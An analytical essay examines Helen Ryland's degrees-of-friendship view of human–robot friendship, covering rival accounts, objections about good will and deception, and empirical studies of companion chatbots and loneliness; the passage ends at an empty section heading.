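# Helen Ryland's degrees-of-friendship view of human–robot friendship

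## The case against robot friendship and two earlier ways of answering it

According to the degrees-of-friendship view, two parties can be friends to a greater or lesser extent, and a person and a robot can already be friends to a small extent. Helen Ryland set out the view in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* (2021), as a contribution to a debate in the ethics of robotics about whether robots built to keep people company could be friends in the proper sense, and whether it would be good for people to treat them that way. Many philosophers before her answered no, drawing on an idea of friendship that goes back to Aristotle.

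Ryland received her doctorate in philosophy from the University of Birmingham in 2020 and became an associate lecturer at the Open University. Her thesis, *On the margins* (2020), is about the moral status of "marginal cases" such as children and people with dementia. In it she argues that personhood comes in degrees, as she later argues about friendship.

The pandemic prompted Ryland's friendship paper. Nancy Jecker (2020) wrote *You've got a friend in me* when half the world's population had been under distancing orders and many care homes had shut out all visitors, including family. She proposed designing robots as companions and friends for lonely older people, both in pandemics and in ageing societies generally. Ryland admires the proposal but thinks it needs defending against philosophers who hold that a robot cannot be a friend. Because the older people who need companions are lonely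 now, she wants a defence that works for existing robots.

The robots relevant to friendship are social robots, which engineers design to have interpersonal relations with people. Ryland cites a broader UNESCO definition that characterises robots by their mobility, interactivity, communication and autonomy, and so includes military robots and robotic vacuum cleaners. Her examples of social robots are Pepper, from SoftBank Robotics, and Buddy, from Blue Frog Robotics, both of which can purportedly recognise and respond to human emotions. Following Jecker, she lists features that make a personal connection more likely: a recognisable human or animal form and basic social behaviour, such as holding a conversation, smiling and making eye contact, with safe touch to come in later models. A robotic vacuum cleaner lacks these features. Some social robots, such as toys, may only run through a few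 rigid routines, while a robot teacher or shop assistant can handle more spontaneous exchanges. Ryland grants that most robots of the time probably had only rudimentary versions of these skills.

### Nine conditions for friendship

Aristotle distinguished friendships of utility, of pleasure and of virtue, and philosophers still commonly follow him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A wealthy friend valued for the money is a utility friend, and a regular tennis partner may be a pleasure friend. Virtue friends value each other's good character and wish each other well for the other's own sake. Aristotle ranked this kind highest, and he denied that love for a lifeless object is friendship at all. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) argues that only a truly virtuous machine, capable of wishing a person well for that person's sake, would have a chance of virtue friendship with a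 human. Nearly all the argument about robot friendship concerns this kind, since few people would deny that a robot can be useful or fun.

Ryland collects nine conditions for friendship from this literature. Some overlap, and authors differ over which they require, but she reports a consensus that some combination of them is necessary.

- Reciprocity: both parties acknowledge the friendship, and each has good will towards the other.
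- Empathy: the friends can understand and relate to each other, which requires them to be fairly alike in their needs and vulnerabilities.
- Self-knowledge: each helps the other to grow, and to see their own strengths and weaknesses as if in a mirror.
- Shared life: they do things together in several areas of life, and enjoy them partly for the company.
- Associative duties: friends owe each other more than they owe strangers, such as better treatment and a readiness to believe them.
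- Affection and well-wishing: friends care about each other, which can mean anything from basic good will to working actively for the other's success.
- Love and admiration based on virtue: they love each other for qualities like kindness and courage.
- Honesty: friends know the truth about each other, by and large, and do not gloss over their bad sides.
- Equality: they are basically social equals, and neither holds power over the other.

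These demands are very different. Anyone can observe shared activities, but empathy and love seem to require an inner life, and equality depends largely on how the rest of society treats the pair. So a robot could do tolerably well at shared activities even if it were hopeless at love.

### The theoretical argument and the ethical argument

Critics use the conditions to build what Ryland calls the theoretical argument:

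1. A relationship is a friendship only if it meets the necessary conditions.
2. Relationships with robots do not meet them. Robots cannot return love, they have no empathy, and they cannot help a person towards self-knowledge.
3. So people cannot be friends with robots.

A critic needs only one of the nine conditions to make this argument, provided that friendship requires it and robots fail it. Hornsby (2025), in *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, rests the case on two, mutual love and mutual recognition. The argument also has a gap between "do not" in its second step and "cannot" in its third. The shortcomings of present robots show only that nobody is friends with a robot yet, unless no robot could ever have what they lack.

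The ethical argument has two parts. The first is that robot friendship involves deception. A person who takes a robot for a friend falsely believes that it can empathise or care, so either the robot has deceived them or they have deceived themselves. Since deception is inherently wrong, so is the friendship. The second is that robot friendship may lead to the mistreatment of other people. People who keep company with "perfect" robots may come to put them ahead of imperfect humans, and will then be more likely to disrespect, exploit or exclude others.

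Ryland accepts that if friendship has these strict conditions, both arguments seem to stand, because most robots, and perhaps all, currently fail at least some of them. This is right for the theoretical argument and plausible for the charge of deception, but she concedes more than she needs to about the treatment of other people. Whether robot company makes humans behave worse towards each other does not depend on whether the robot meets a definition of friendship.

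Ryland argues that not all of these conditions are necessary for friendship, and she keeps only mutual good will as the minimum. She first considers two other answers that would preserve more of Aristotle's account.

### Dropping the outdated conditions

The simplest reply is to drop the conditions that human friendships do not meet either. This approach comes from Cocking and Kennett's *Friendship and Moral Danger* (2000), which is about friendship in general rather than robots. They argue that a relationship can lead someone morally astray and still be a real friendship, valuable in its own right. If they are right, friends need not be moral models who improve one another, and the conditions of self-knowledge and of love based on virtue can be dropped. Ryland suggests that a similar argument would also rule out the equality condition, since people make friends across differences of class,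 race and education. Her example is the 1985 film *The Breakfast Club*, in which five pupils of very different social standing become friends in detention.

She then raises two objections. First, removing these three conditions leaves six, and robots may fail those as well. It is an open question whether a robot can empathise, or whether people and robots can have special duties to each other. Second, an old-fashioned condition may still be necessary for friendship. A defender of Aristotle could restate the self-knowledge condition in less moralising terms, so that friends reflect who we are rather than who we ought to become, and still call it necessary.

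The point about the six remaining conditions seems decisive, because removing conditions from the list achieves nothing until every necessary condition that robots fail is gone. The point about old-fashioned conditions is weaker, at least against Cocking and Kennett, who argue from cases rather than from changing tastes. One real friendship without moral improvement is enough to show that friendship does not require it. Ryland reasons in the same way when she defends her own view by referring back to friendships between unequals.

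A more general worry about relaxing the conditions for friendship is that whatever meets the relaxed ones might be only friend-like, a "quasi-friend". Ryland replies that this assumes the original conditions were correct, which is the point in dispute. She adds that any new conditions would apply to human friends too, so robots would not be friends in some special, lesser sense.

### Danaher's modernised conditions

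In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), John Danaher argued more boldly that robots can plausibly be virtue friends, the kind that critics had thought furthest out of reach. He defined virtue friendship as resting on mutual good will and arising from mutual admiration and shared values (quoted in Prescott and Robillard's *Are friends electric?*). He gave it four conditions: mutuality, authenticity, equality and diversity (friends deal with each other in many parts of life). These correspond roughly to reciprocity, honesty, equality and shared life among the nine.

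Danaher asks how far human friends meet each condition and holds robots to the same standard. His own friends are not his equals in every ability; some have far more physical dexterity, and most are more sociable. He also doesn't see them in every part of their lives. Friendship therefore needs only imperfect equality and imperfect diversity. Robots already surpass people at some things and fall short at others, which arguably makes them imperfect equals, and a drone could accompany someone to almost any activity. For mutuality and authenticity, he appeals to behaviour. Among humans, he thinks, these conditions amount to consistent performances: a friend says and does things that suggest shared interests and values, and rarely does anything that suggests an ulterior motive. If so, a robot that behaves this way should meet them too.

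Ryland starts with equality, which she thinks depends on more than abilities. Robots also differ from people in moral, legal and social status, in what they are made of, and in what threatens them (hacking and power loss for robots, illness for people). She imagines two humans, Ann and Catherine. Ann has full standing as a person and the rights that go with it, while Catherine has a lower standing, perhaps because she belongs to an ostracised group or has dementia, and lacks some of Ann's rights. Ryland says it would be wrong to call the two "imperfectly equal" because they are unequal, and that the same is true of a human and a robot.

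This criticism is fair to the passages Ryland quotes, where Danaher does measure equality by abilities, but it less clearly hurts his conclusion. Ann and Catherine could surely be friends, and Ryland cannot easily deny it given her own discussion of *The Breakfast Club*. But if they can be friends, then human friendship does not require equal status, and by Danaher's method neither does friendship with a robot. Danaher also had another definition available. When he announced *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, he mentioned that the paper began as a blog post, and in a 2017 post on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) he had defined equality as the parties' perceiving themselves to be on an equal footing. Ann can regard Catherine as her equal whatever their legal status. Whether a robot perceives its footing at all is a different problem from the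 one Ryland raises.

Ryland objects to imperfect diversity on the ground that accompanying someone is too passive. People want a friend to take part in the occasion, engage with them and enjoy it too, and a drone hovering nearby does none of this. The drone was a poor example, and the criticism is fair. Ryland adds that if diversity means active engagement in some parts of life, Danaher himself implies that current robots fall short, because he admits that they will have narrow domains of competence for now. This seems hasty, since Danaher counts as friends some people he meets only in certain contexts, so a robot that could take part in one or two activities might still qualify.

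Ryland next argues that Danaher's conditions are too easy to meet. An iPhone is better than its owner at remembering and organising, worse at making art, and can go wherever the owner goes. On Danaher's account it appears to have both imperfect equality and imperfect diversity, yet there is something wrong with saying that anyone could befriend an iPhone. This example alone proves little, because the phone has met only two of Danaher's four conditions, so Ryland uses Alexa, the voice assistant on her phone, for the others. Alexa will talk about dinosaurs for as long as Ryland likes, never sounds bored and never tells her to stop. That looks like a consistent performance of a shared interest, but it does not make Alexa her friend or show that Alexa has any interest in dinosaurs.

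Of Ryland's objections, this one does the most damage to Danaher's wording. He could respond by requiring a wider range of performances, some of them unprompted, so that Alexa would sometimes have to bring up dinosaurs first. Ryland anticipates this and replies that very few robots, if any, would then qualify, so Danaher could not show that people can be friends with robots now. Danaher had more or less said so. In the IEET post he wrote that robots' performances were not yet good enough, and that friendship would become possible once nobody could tell them from human ones. A robot that listened tirelessly to talk of dinosaurs would presumably fail that test. According to The Conversation's *Will robots make good friends?*, he also admits that robots meeting Aristotle's criteria are a considerable way off. In the 2019 paper he claimed that robots can meet the conditions or soon will. Showing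 that the friendships are possible today was mostly the aim of Ryland, who has Jecker's isolated people in mind, so it is a little unfair to fault Danaher for not doing it.

Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, argues that people have more than behaviour to go on. They know that they have feelings and can reasonably suppose that other humans do too. With an AI system, they know roughly what kind of process produces the words, and this undermines the performance, just as a theatre audience doubts the sincerity of the feelings on stage because it knows it is watching actors. Ryland does not criticise Danaher this strongly, and it would be awkward for her to do so, since her own view requires robots to have good will.

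As a fallback, Danaher argues that even if robots cannot be virtue friends, they can still be useful or pleasant ones, and can support virtue friendships between humans. In the IEET post he called this by far the more important reply, and he told the story of Boomer, a bomb-disposal robot in Iraq whose unit gave it a military funeral with a 21-gun salute. In a footnote, Ryland finds the fallback plausible but sets it aside, partly because the theoretical argument is mainly about virtue friendship. Her other reason comes from the philosophers Barbro Fröding and Martin Peterson, who hold that in all three kinds of friendship one must find the friend useful and pleasant because one loves him, not the other way round. It is not clear that Danaher's useful and pleasant robots meet that condition.

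Ryland's use of this borrowed condition is odd, since she is about to treat love as optional, and she gives only a footnote to a reply that Danaher thought so important. Danaher says in the post that useful and pleasant friendships can be one-sided, as the soldiers' attachment to Boomer presumably was. Ryland could have given the better answer that, on her view as on Aristotle's, a bond in which only one party wishes the other well is not a friendship of any kind.

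## A threshold and optional components: how the view works

Ryland keeps the nine conditions but makes nearly all of them optional. She calls mutual good will a threshold condition, meaning that two parties who lack it are not friends to any degree. Two parties who have it can be friends at least minimally. She calls the other features components, and a friendship is stronger the more of them it has.

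Ryland still draws on the philosophical tradition. She assumes that philosophers, who have discussed friendship for millennia, have picked out broadly the right features. She also compares her approach with defences of online friendship, which hold that technology has made the concept of friendship more open. In 2010, Marti thought that children who grow up with digital forms of friendship might soon extend the concept to robots. Ryland wants to specify how the concept is flexible. A change in how people use the word would be weak support for her view by itself, because they might just be using it more loosely. Her main support comes from examples of human friends.

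### Why good will is the threshold

Ryland has two reasons for singling out good will. One is that nobody can be friends with a person they want to harm. She discusses a case from a 2018 master's thesis by Tistelgren, in which a psychopath meets most of the conditions for friendship. Tistelgren worries that the psychopath may be deceiving us, while Ryland argues that anyone he is trying to harm is his victim, and being someone's victim seems incompatible with being their friend. Her other reason is that features like empathy only amount to friendship when good will lies behind them. As a teacher, she can empathise with her students and share activities with them (lessons), but without mutual good will they are not friends to any degree.

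The psychopath example shows only that ill will excludes friendship. It leaves open whether people who are indifferent to each other could be friends. The teacher example supports the threshold better, since a teacher who was indifferent to the students would hardly be their friend. But it also suggests that good will is not enough. Most teachers wish their students well, and many students wish them well in return. With empathy and lessons added, they are friends on Ryland's view, and above the lowest degree. Prvulovich raises the same difficulty for Munn and Weijers, who also defend friendship with AI, by pointing out that a nurse and a patient can care about each other without being friends. Ryland could consistently reply that these are weak friendships, but then many relationships that are merely cordial would count as friendships.

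Ryland's threshold keeps only the good-will half of the old reciprocity condition. She never says that she is splitting the condition, but in her examples the other half, acknowledgement, is a component that one friend has and two lack. Aristotle thought acknowledgement was essential. He argued in *The Nicomachean Ethics* that people who have never met can wish each other well, but cannot be friends while neither knows how the other feels. If good will is enough, two novelists who have read each other's books and privately hope for each other's success are already friends.

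Aristotle also thought good will too slight to be friendship. Spectators may feel good will toward a competitor in a contest and share his hopes, but they would not go to any trouble for him. Aristotle called good will the beginning of friendship or, stretching the term, "inactive friendship", which becomes true friendship if it lasts and grows intimate.

Ryland's wording allows a stricter reading. She writes that parties who meet the threshold "can have" at least a minimal degree of friendship, which may mean that good will suffices or only that it makes friendship possible. None of her examples has good will alone. If she also required at least one component, she would exclude the spectators and probably the novelists, but she would keep the friendly teacher and everything she needs for her case about robots.

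### Bill, May and Sam

Ryland illustrates the view with three hypothetical friends. She shares work, corporate bonding and after-work drinks with Bill. May is a pen pal whom she knows only online, and Sam is an old friend. The bottom row of the table shows how her view applies to a robot like Pepper or Buddy.

| Friend | Mutual good will | Components | Number of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill, a work friend | Yes | Shared activities | 1 |
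| May, a virtual pen pal | Yes | Perceived equality, empathy | 2 |
| Sam, an old friend | Yes | Acknowledgement, empathy, shared activities, associative duties | 4 |
| A social robot of 2021 | In dispute | Shared activities | 1 |

Ryland thinks she is clearly closer to May than to Bill, and closest to Sam. She regards all three as genuine friends.

The bottom row follows from what Ryland writes, though she does not draw up a profile for a robot. She thinks many existing social robots can share at least some activities with people. She reserves empathy for more advanced robots that might have feelings, and concedes that this idea is controversial. Her best example is Maggie, a robot whose developers claimed in 2013 that it could implement fear. If an ordinary social robot has good will, it therefore has the same profile as Bill. Ryland makes the comparison herself when she argues that a weak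 friendship with a robot could bring real social benefits, as her friendship with Bill does. Nobody can be best friends with a robot yet, because no robot is likely to have all the components, but the friendships can grow stronger as robots improve.

The robot matches Bill less closely than the table suggests. Ryland's label "shared activities" omits the variety and enjoyment that the original shared-life condition required. Bill's activities all revolve around work, and a robot may not enjoy anything.

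### Counting the components

Ryland's ranking of her friends is harder to justify than it looks, but Sam clearly belongs above Bill, because he has Bill's one component and three more. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend a general principle of this kind, called Strong Pareto: one thing is better overall than another if it is better in one respect and at least as good in all the others. Applied to friendship, the principle puts Sam above Bill without anyone having to decide how much each component matters.

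It does not settle the other two comparisons. Sam has more components than May but lacks her perceived equality, and May has two components to Bill's one but lacks his shared activities. Ryland has to count components to rank these pairs, and counting gives the right answer only if the components matter about equally. She assigns them no weights, and it isn't obvious that they matter about equally. Someone who sees Bill every day and goes for a drink with him every Friday might well feel closer to him than to a sympathetic pen pal.

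The count also depends on how one divides up the list. If work and after-work drinks were separate components, Bill would tie with May, and Ryland has already turned one condition into two by splitting reciprocity. The same difficulty arises outside friendship. Many adjectives are multidimensional, meaning that whether they apply depends on several underlying respects (D'Ambrosio and Hedden 2023, *Multidimensional Adjectives*). "Close", said of friends, looks like one of them. People use such words without a formula, so the missing weights leave some of Ryland's rankings unsupported but do not make the idea of degrees of friendship meaningless.

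A component can also be partly present. In an earlier footnote Ryland promises to show that humans and robots can meet the same conditions "to different degrees", yet in her three profiles she treats every component as either present or absent. Partial components would make the view more realistic, since a robot's shared activities could then count for less than Bill's. But the number of components would no longer determine how strong a friendship is, because two people with a little of every component might be less close than two with a great deal of empathy and not much else.

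The affection and well-wishing component overlaps with the threshold, because at its lower end it is just basic good will. Ryland notes the overlap with reciprocity but keeps the two apart because other authors sometimes do. That was harmless while both were necessary conditions, but once good will is the threshold, every friend automatically has one component. Ryland avoids the problem in practice by leaving affection out of all three profiles, though it is strange that an old friend like Sam should lack it. The obvious fix is to count only active care that goes beyond basic good will.

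None of this damages her central claim, because a relationship can be a weak friendship without being ranked against others. She also does not need to count components to say that a friendship with a robot becomes stronger if the robot acquires empathy and loses nothing else. Counting matters when someone compares a robot with a human friend who has different components.

### Whether a robot has good will

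A robot can be as much a friend as Bill only if it wishes its owner well. In a footnote, Ryland anticipates the objection that robots show us no good will. She calls it common but "largely baseless", and blames it on dystopian fiction about murderous machines. She agrees that a robot that wanted to kill us would not be our friend, but replies that engineers design social robots to be teachers, companions or priests, and program them not to harm people.

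This answers the wrong objection, because people who doubt that Pepper has good will usually think it has no attitude towards anyone, not that it has ill will. A lift, for example, has brakes to stop it from dropping its passengers, but it has no attitude towards them. In *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962) distinguished good will from "its absence or its opposite", and listed indifference alongside contempt and malevolence among the attitudes that people mind in others. He was writing about humans, but Ryland needs the same distinction for robots.

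The gap is easy to miss because Ryland explains good will mainly by its opposite, wanting to hurt or exploit someone. This causes few problems among humans, because people who choose to spend time together and don't want to hurt each other usually wish each other well. We can't assume that a machine with no wish to hurt someone also wishes them well.

In *Could you hate a robot?* (2021), published a few weeks before the friendship paper, Ryland argues that hating someone involves wanting things to go badly for them. If so, good will presumably involves wanting things to go well for them, which is a more demanding standard, and safe programming does not show that a robot meets it. But the same paper also suggests a better defence of the claim that robots can have good will. Ryland takes seriously the claim that Maggie has drives and motivations, or at least robot equivalents of them. A robot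 with a drive to promote its owner's welfare might likewise have the robot equivalent of good will. She would still have to show that ordinary social robots have such drives, and she admits that the claim is controversial even for Maggie.

She could also point out that designers build social robots to help people, which is closer to good will than merely not harming them. But then the good will may belong to the designers rather than the robots. Strawson observes that we feel grateful to someone who benefits us out of good will, but not to someone who benefits us only incidentally while pursuing another aim. According to Aristotle, a person who wants others to prosper so that he can profit from them has good will only towards himself. A company that sells robot companions may fit that description, and in any case its customers are not hoping to befriend the company.

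The human must also have good will toward the robot. Aristotle thought it ridiculous to wish wine well, except in the sense of hoping that it will keep. Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue in *With Friends Like These* that nobody can care about an AI system for its own sake, because it has no good of its own.

### Phones and chatbots

If safe programming were enough for good will, Ryland would have to count as friends the machines she wanted to exclude. She argued against Danaher that Alexa is not her friend, no matter how long it can talk with her about dinosaurs. Yet nobody programmed Alexa to harm her, and talking about dinosaurs is a shared activity, so Alexa seems to fit Bill's profile as well as Pepper does. Ryland does not test her own view against this case. She could demand more of good will, or deny that a voice assistant really shares in a conversation, but either change would cast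 doubt on Pepper too. If she accepted Alexa as a very weak friend, she could no longer object that Danaher's conditions are too easy to meet.

Ryland's restriction to social robots comes from her choice of topic. Neither the threshold nor any of the components requires a body. Her own friendship with May is entirely virtual, and she allows that friendship can exist "mechanically" or online as well as in the real world. The UNESCO definition of a robot requires mobility, which excludes chatbots, but on Ryland's view a chatbot could be a friend on the same terms as a robot.

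Chatbots may well be a more important case than robots. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) forecasts the number of AI systems with mind-like traits in the coming decades and expects robots to be a relatively small share of them. The largest group will most likely be consumer products with a personality, such as virtual friends.

These systems can also do more than Alexa, Ryland's example. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a chatbot marketed as a companion, and interviewed 30. Replika makes voice calls and remembers past conversations, and its users can choose to have it as a friend or a romantic partner. Users of each system liked the personalised replies and the sense of emotional resonance. Some confided in ChatGPT about their feelings, although its makers present it mainly as a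 tool for practical tasks. Users also valued the chatbots' endless tolerance, which Ryland had noticed in Alexa.

Such a chatbot might have more of Ryland's optional components than Bill does. It shares activities with its user and, if a menu setting counts as acknowledgement, it acknowledges the friendship. Some people would add empathy. But a system can remember what someone told it last week and reply warmly without wishing them well, so these abilities add components without showing that it meets the threshold. Users seem to have felt this difference, since Manoli and colleagues found that participants formed deep attachments to chatbots while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities.

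### Weak friendships as genuine ones

Even if a robot had good will, a critic might think the resulting friendship too thin to be worth arguing about. Ryland considers the charge that contemporary friendship is only, in the words of the philosopher Sven Nyholm, "some fairly watered-down and less interesting sense of friendship". According to Utrecht University's *Can humans be friends with a robot?*, Nyholm thinks robots cannot create intimate connections because they have no emotions.

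Ryland sympathises with the charge and suspects that most philosophers would agree with it, but she disagrees. She replies that a low degree of friendship is still genuine and can be both desirable and philosophically interesting. Her best evidence is Bill, the work friend. Few people would deny that he is a friend, or say that he is one only in a diluted sense because he is less close than Sam. A robot that met the same conditions as Bill would be a friend in the same sense.

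This is a good answer to the "watered-down" objection, provided that the robot really has what Bill has, but it is less convincing against the "less interesting" objection. Nyholm could agree that Bill is a friend and add that the debate was about whether a robot could be a friend like Sam. Prvulovich suspects that philosophers bring in degrees of friendship to compensate for a thin definition, and notes that AI friends often end up near the bottom of the scale. Ryland can accept this low ranking, since she claims only a weak friendship for current robots. A friend like Bill might matter a great deal to the isolated people Jecker wanted to help.

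Ryland adds that her three friendships differ in degree and not in kind, although any of them could also be a friendship of utility, pleasure or virtue. These claims are compatible. Aristotle argued that things of different kinds can also differ in degree, so degrees of friendship don't show that there is only one kind. But Ryland draws her components mostly from accounts of virtue friendship, so her scale may underrate Bill, who could be an excellent pleasure friend and still score badly on it.

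Calling a relationship a quasi-friendship is a more serious criticism than calling it a weak friendship, because it means there is no friendship. Hornsby applies the term to relationships that are "apparently but not really" friendships. People can imagine that a robot meets the necessary conditions, and the robot can imitate common features of friendship, such as giving presents, spending time together and exchanging kind words. Ryland rejects the label for robots, but her own view allows for such cases. If a machine shared someone's activities but had no good will, it would have an optional component of friendship without meeting the threshold, and Ryland would have to conclude that it was not a friend. Whether Pepper is a weak friend or only a quasi-friend therefore depends on its good will, which Ryland defends in a footnote.

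## Deception and the neglect of other people

Ryland believes her view also answers the ethical argument that robot friendships deceive people and make them more likely to mistreat one another. Her answer is about a page long, and she offers it as a supplement to other philosophers' earlier replies.

### When a robot's appearance deceives

A robot may mislead a person by smiling and asking about their day as if it cared, or people who badly want a companion may convince themselves they have one. According to Sharkey and Sharkey's *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021), the philosopher Robert Sparrow regards such self-deception as inherently wrong because it violates a duty to see the world as it is.

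Sharkey and Sharkey argue that a robot deceives if its appearance and programmed behaviour create the illusion that it has feelings, or that it understands or loves someone. They focus on the person who ends up with the false belief, so a robot can deceive even if it has no intentions and its makers only wanted to entertain. For example, the viceroy butterfly escapes birds because it looks like the inedible monarch, and some people with dementia take toy dolls for real babies and try to feed them. Sorell and Draper, however, count something as deception only if someone creates the false belief on purpose. For them, Paro, a furry robotic seal that comforts older people, deceives nobody, since it can give comfort without anyone trying to pass it off as a real seal.

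Sharkey and Sharkey's account suits this debate better, because a lonely person who wrongly thinks a robot loves them is in the same position whatever its makers intended. But it makes the two kinds of deception harder to tell apart. People grow attached even to robot vacuum cleaners, so the illusion often needs both a design that encourages it and a person willing to believe it. Sharkey and Sharkey therefore divide responsibility among developers, marketers and users.

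They also think that some of these deceptions are harmless or even good for people, and that deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society. This premise is weaker and more plausible than the ethical argument's premise that deception is wrong in itself. But it makes the charge of deception depend largely on whether the company of robots does damage, such as leading people to neglect each other.

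Ryland found three replies in the literature. Danaher denies that robot friendships involve deception. Mark Coeckelbergh argues that deception between friends is not always wrong. Jecker and Danaher argue that befriending robots does not make people more likely to disrespect, exploit or exclude other humans.

Ryland calls all three replies viable, but she cannot easily use the first. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), Danaher considers robots that give signs of inner states, such as emotions, and argues that this is not really deception, although critics often call it that. He reserves "betrayal" for robots that hide abilities or goals they do have. His position fits his general view that consistent behaviour is the only evidence we have with human friends. But Ryland rejected that view when she denied that Alexa's tireless talk about dinosaurs shows an interest in them. If a robot can seem interested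 without real interest, it can also seem to care without really caring, and someone can mistake this for real care.

### Less to be deceived about

Ryland replies to the charge of deception by arguing that her view requires people to believe less about their robots, since a robot friend need not empathise with people or love them. Someone could therefore count Pepper as a weak friend while knowing that it feels nothing for them.

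This is an advantage over accounts on which a friend must have a rich inner life, because it removes most of the false beliefs that worried the critics. But it leaves the belief that the robot has good will, the one thing Ryland requires of every friendship. If Pepper has none, a person who considers it a friend in her sense is mistaken. Constantinescu, Uszkai and colleagues (2022), in *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*, describe a similar worry, that good will towards a robot is one-sided and leads to self-deception.

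Prescott and Robillard suggest a reply to the charge of deception in *Are friends electric?* People suspend disbelief at the theatre and do not complain that the actors are deceiving them. An adult who knowingly enjoys a robot's show of affection in the same spirit is not deceived either. But this does not help Ryland show that the robot has good will towards its owner. If the owner is only playing along with the idea that the robot wishes them well, the two are not friends.

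Another problem is that users may believe more about a robot than Ryland's theory claims. Whether a robot deceives its owner depends on what the owner believes, and the robot's smile and advertising can influence that belief however modest the theory is. Sharkey and Sharkey mention a robot called Cozmo, whose promoters said it had "real emotions". A child who believes this has a false belief about Cozmo.

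Ryland could fairly reply that the advertising is then at fault rather than the friendship, and that a well-informed owner would not make the mistake. This would show that robot friendship need not involve deception, but it would not justify the unqualified claim in her introduction that these friendships "are not deceptive". When she argues the point, she says only that the worry is "less problematic" on her account, which is more accurate.

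Many adult users do seem to be well informed. The users whom Manoli and colleagues studied did not think their chatbots were sentient, however attached they were. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* classes such cases as "partial deception", in which people know what a machine is but still respond to it emotionally, often without noticing its effect on them. This stretches the word "deception", since a person who cries at a film has not usually been deceived. If it does count as deception, Ryland's reply does not address it, because having only true beliefs about the robot would not prevent it.

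Another version of the charge does not depend on empathy or love. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, points out that the company behind an AI companion can change how it behaves at any time, and the user can do nothing about it from within the relationship. In February 2023, a Replika update removed sexually explicit roleplay, and users described companions they had known for months or years as "cold" and "distant". Lange argues that it is wrong, other things being equal, to design products that encourage people to expect the commitment of a personal relationship when the company keeps this power. His argument is about AI companions, but it should apply equally to a robot whose manufacturer can change its personality remotely. Even if such a robot had something like good will, its owner would be wrong to rely on that good will as they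 would on a friend's.

### Whether robots displace people

Ryland argues that someone can have human, robot and animal friends, and that one kind of friendship need not replace or overshadow another. She therefore concludes that we need not worry that befriending robots will "necessarily" cause us to favour them over imperfect humans.

Friendship with a robot does not necessarily lead people to neglect each other, but this doesn't answer the objection that it makes neglect more likely. Ryland's comparison with animals gives some reassurance, since plenty of people keep a dog without dropping their friends. But a talking robot might replace conversations with those friends in a way a dog cannot. Sharkey and Sharkey worry that children could come to prefer a companion that always agrees, listens and puts up with selfish behaviour.

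They also describe a kind of neglect that Ryland does not discuss, in which the robot's owner is the one neglected. Relatives and carers may decide that a robot is meeting an older person's social needs, and visit less. This matters a great deal for Jecker's proposal, because it would harm the people she wants to help. Ryland's view could even encourage it, if a family hears that their grandmother now has a genuine friend and misses the qualification that the friendship is weak.

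Only evidence can settle how likely any of this is, and most of the recent evidence is about chatbots. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to chatbots with invented personalities, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were using the chatbots more intensively or more personally at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person. The association was small. One standard deviation more chatbot use went with about 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations less time with people.

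These figures do not show that the chatbots caused the difference. The researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they could not check whether it had fallen. People who already saw little of others may have turned to chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, found some support for this explanation when they followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Feeling less socially connected predicted more social use of chatbots later, while chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Chatbot use did predict an increase in emotional isolation, which they measured with a single question.

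A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to use the chatbot at random. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, recruited 183 people and assigned them either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a broad measure that includes feelings of belonging), or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. This result slightly favours Ryland's view. But three weeks of ten-minute chats, which the participants were paid to have, may be weak evidence about someone who has confided in a companion every evening for years.

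Chatbots may reduce human contact even when their users aren't looking for a companion. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Those who stopped for two weeks had more contact with people in person and became somewhat less lonely than the one-day group, and some said they had asked friends, family or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. More people dropped out of the one-day group, which makes the comparison a little less reliable, but this is still the best evidence here that AI use itself reduces human contact. It fits the ethical argument only loosely, because these people had turned to AI for practical help, not because they preferred a "perfect"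 friend to imperfect humans.

Evidence about chatbots transfers only partly to robots. A chatbot on a phone is available everywhere and can talk about almost anything, while a robot like Pepper stays in one place and, at least when Ryland was writing, could talk about much less. Robots can also bring people together. Prescott and Robillard report that Paro has encouraged adults with dementia to interact as a group, and that robots in one community of older adults drew residents into the shared space and started conversations between them. But they also cite a review in which physically present robots influenced people more than robots or characters on a screen, so a robot could compete more strongly than a chatbot for someone's attention.

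One recent trial did use a physical robot, with people much like those Jecker had in mind. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, randomised 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in or near Tokyo. One group had a small talking robot, BOCCO emo, at home for four weeks. Among the 68 people who completed the trial, loneliness fell about three points more in the robot group than in the control group, on a scale from 20 to 80. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they saw or phoned friends and relatives.

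Ryland could cite this as a case of a robot helping isolated people without displacing anyone. But the trial was small and short, and human operators wrote the robot's personal replies. Family members could also send messages through it. The participants were partly enjoying human company through the robot, and any good will they received may well have come from the operators.

There is reasonable evidence that heavy users of companion chatbots see less of other people, but only weak evidence that the companionship causes this, and very little evidence about robots. Ryland can reasonably say that neglect is not inevitable, but she has not shown that it is unlikely, and nothing in the degrees-of-friendship view could show this.

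### Learning tolerance from robots

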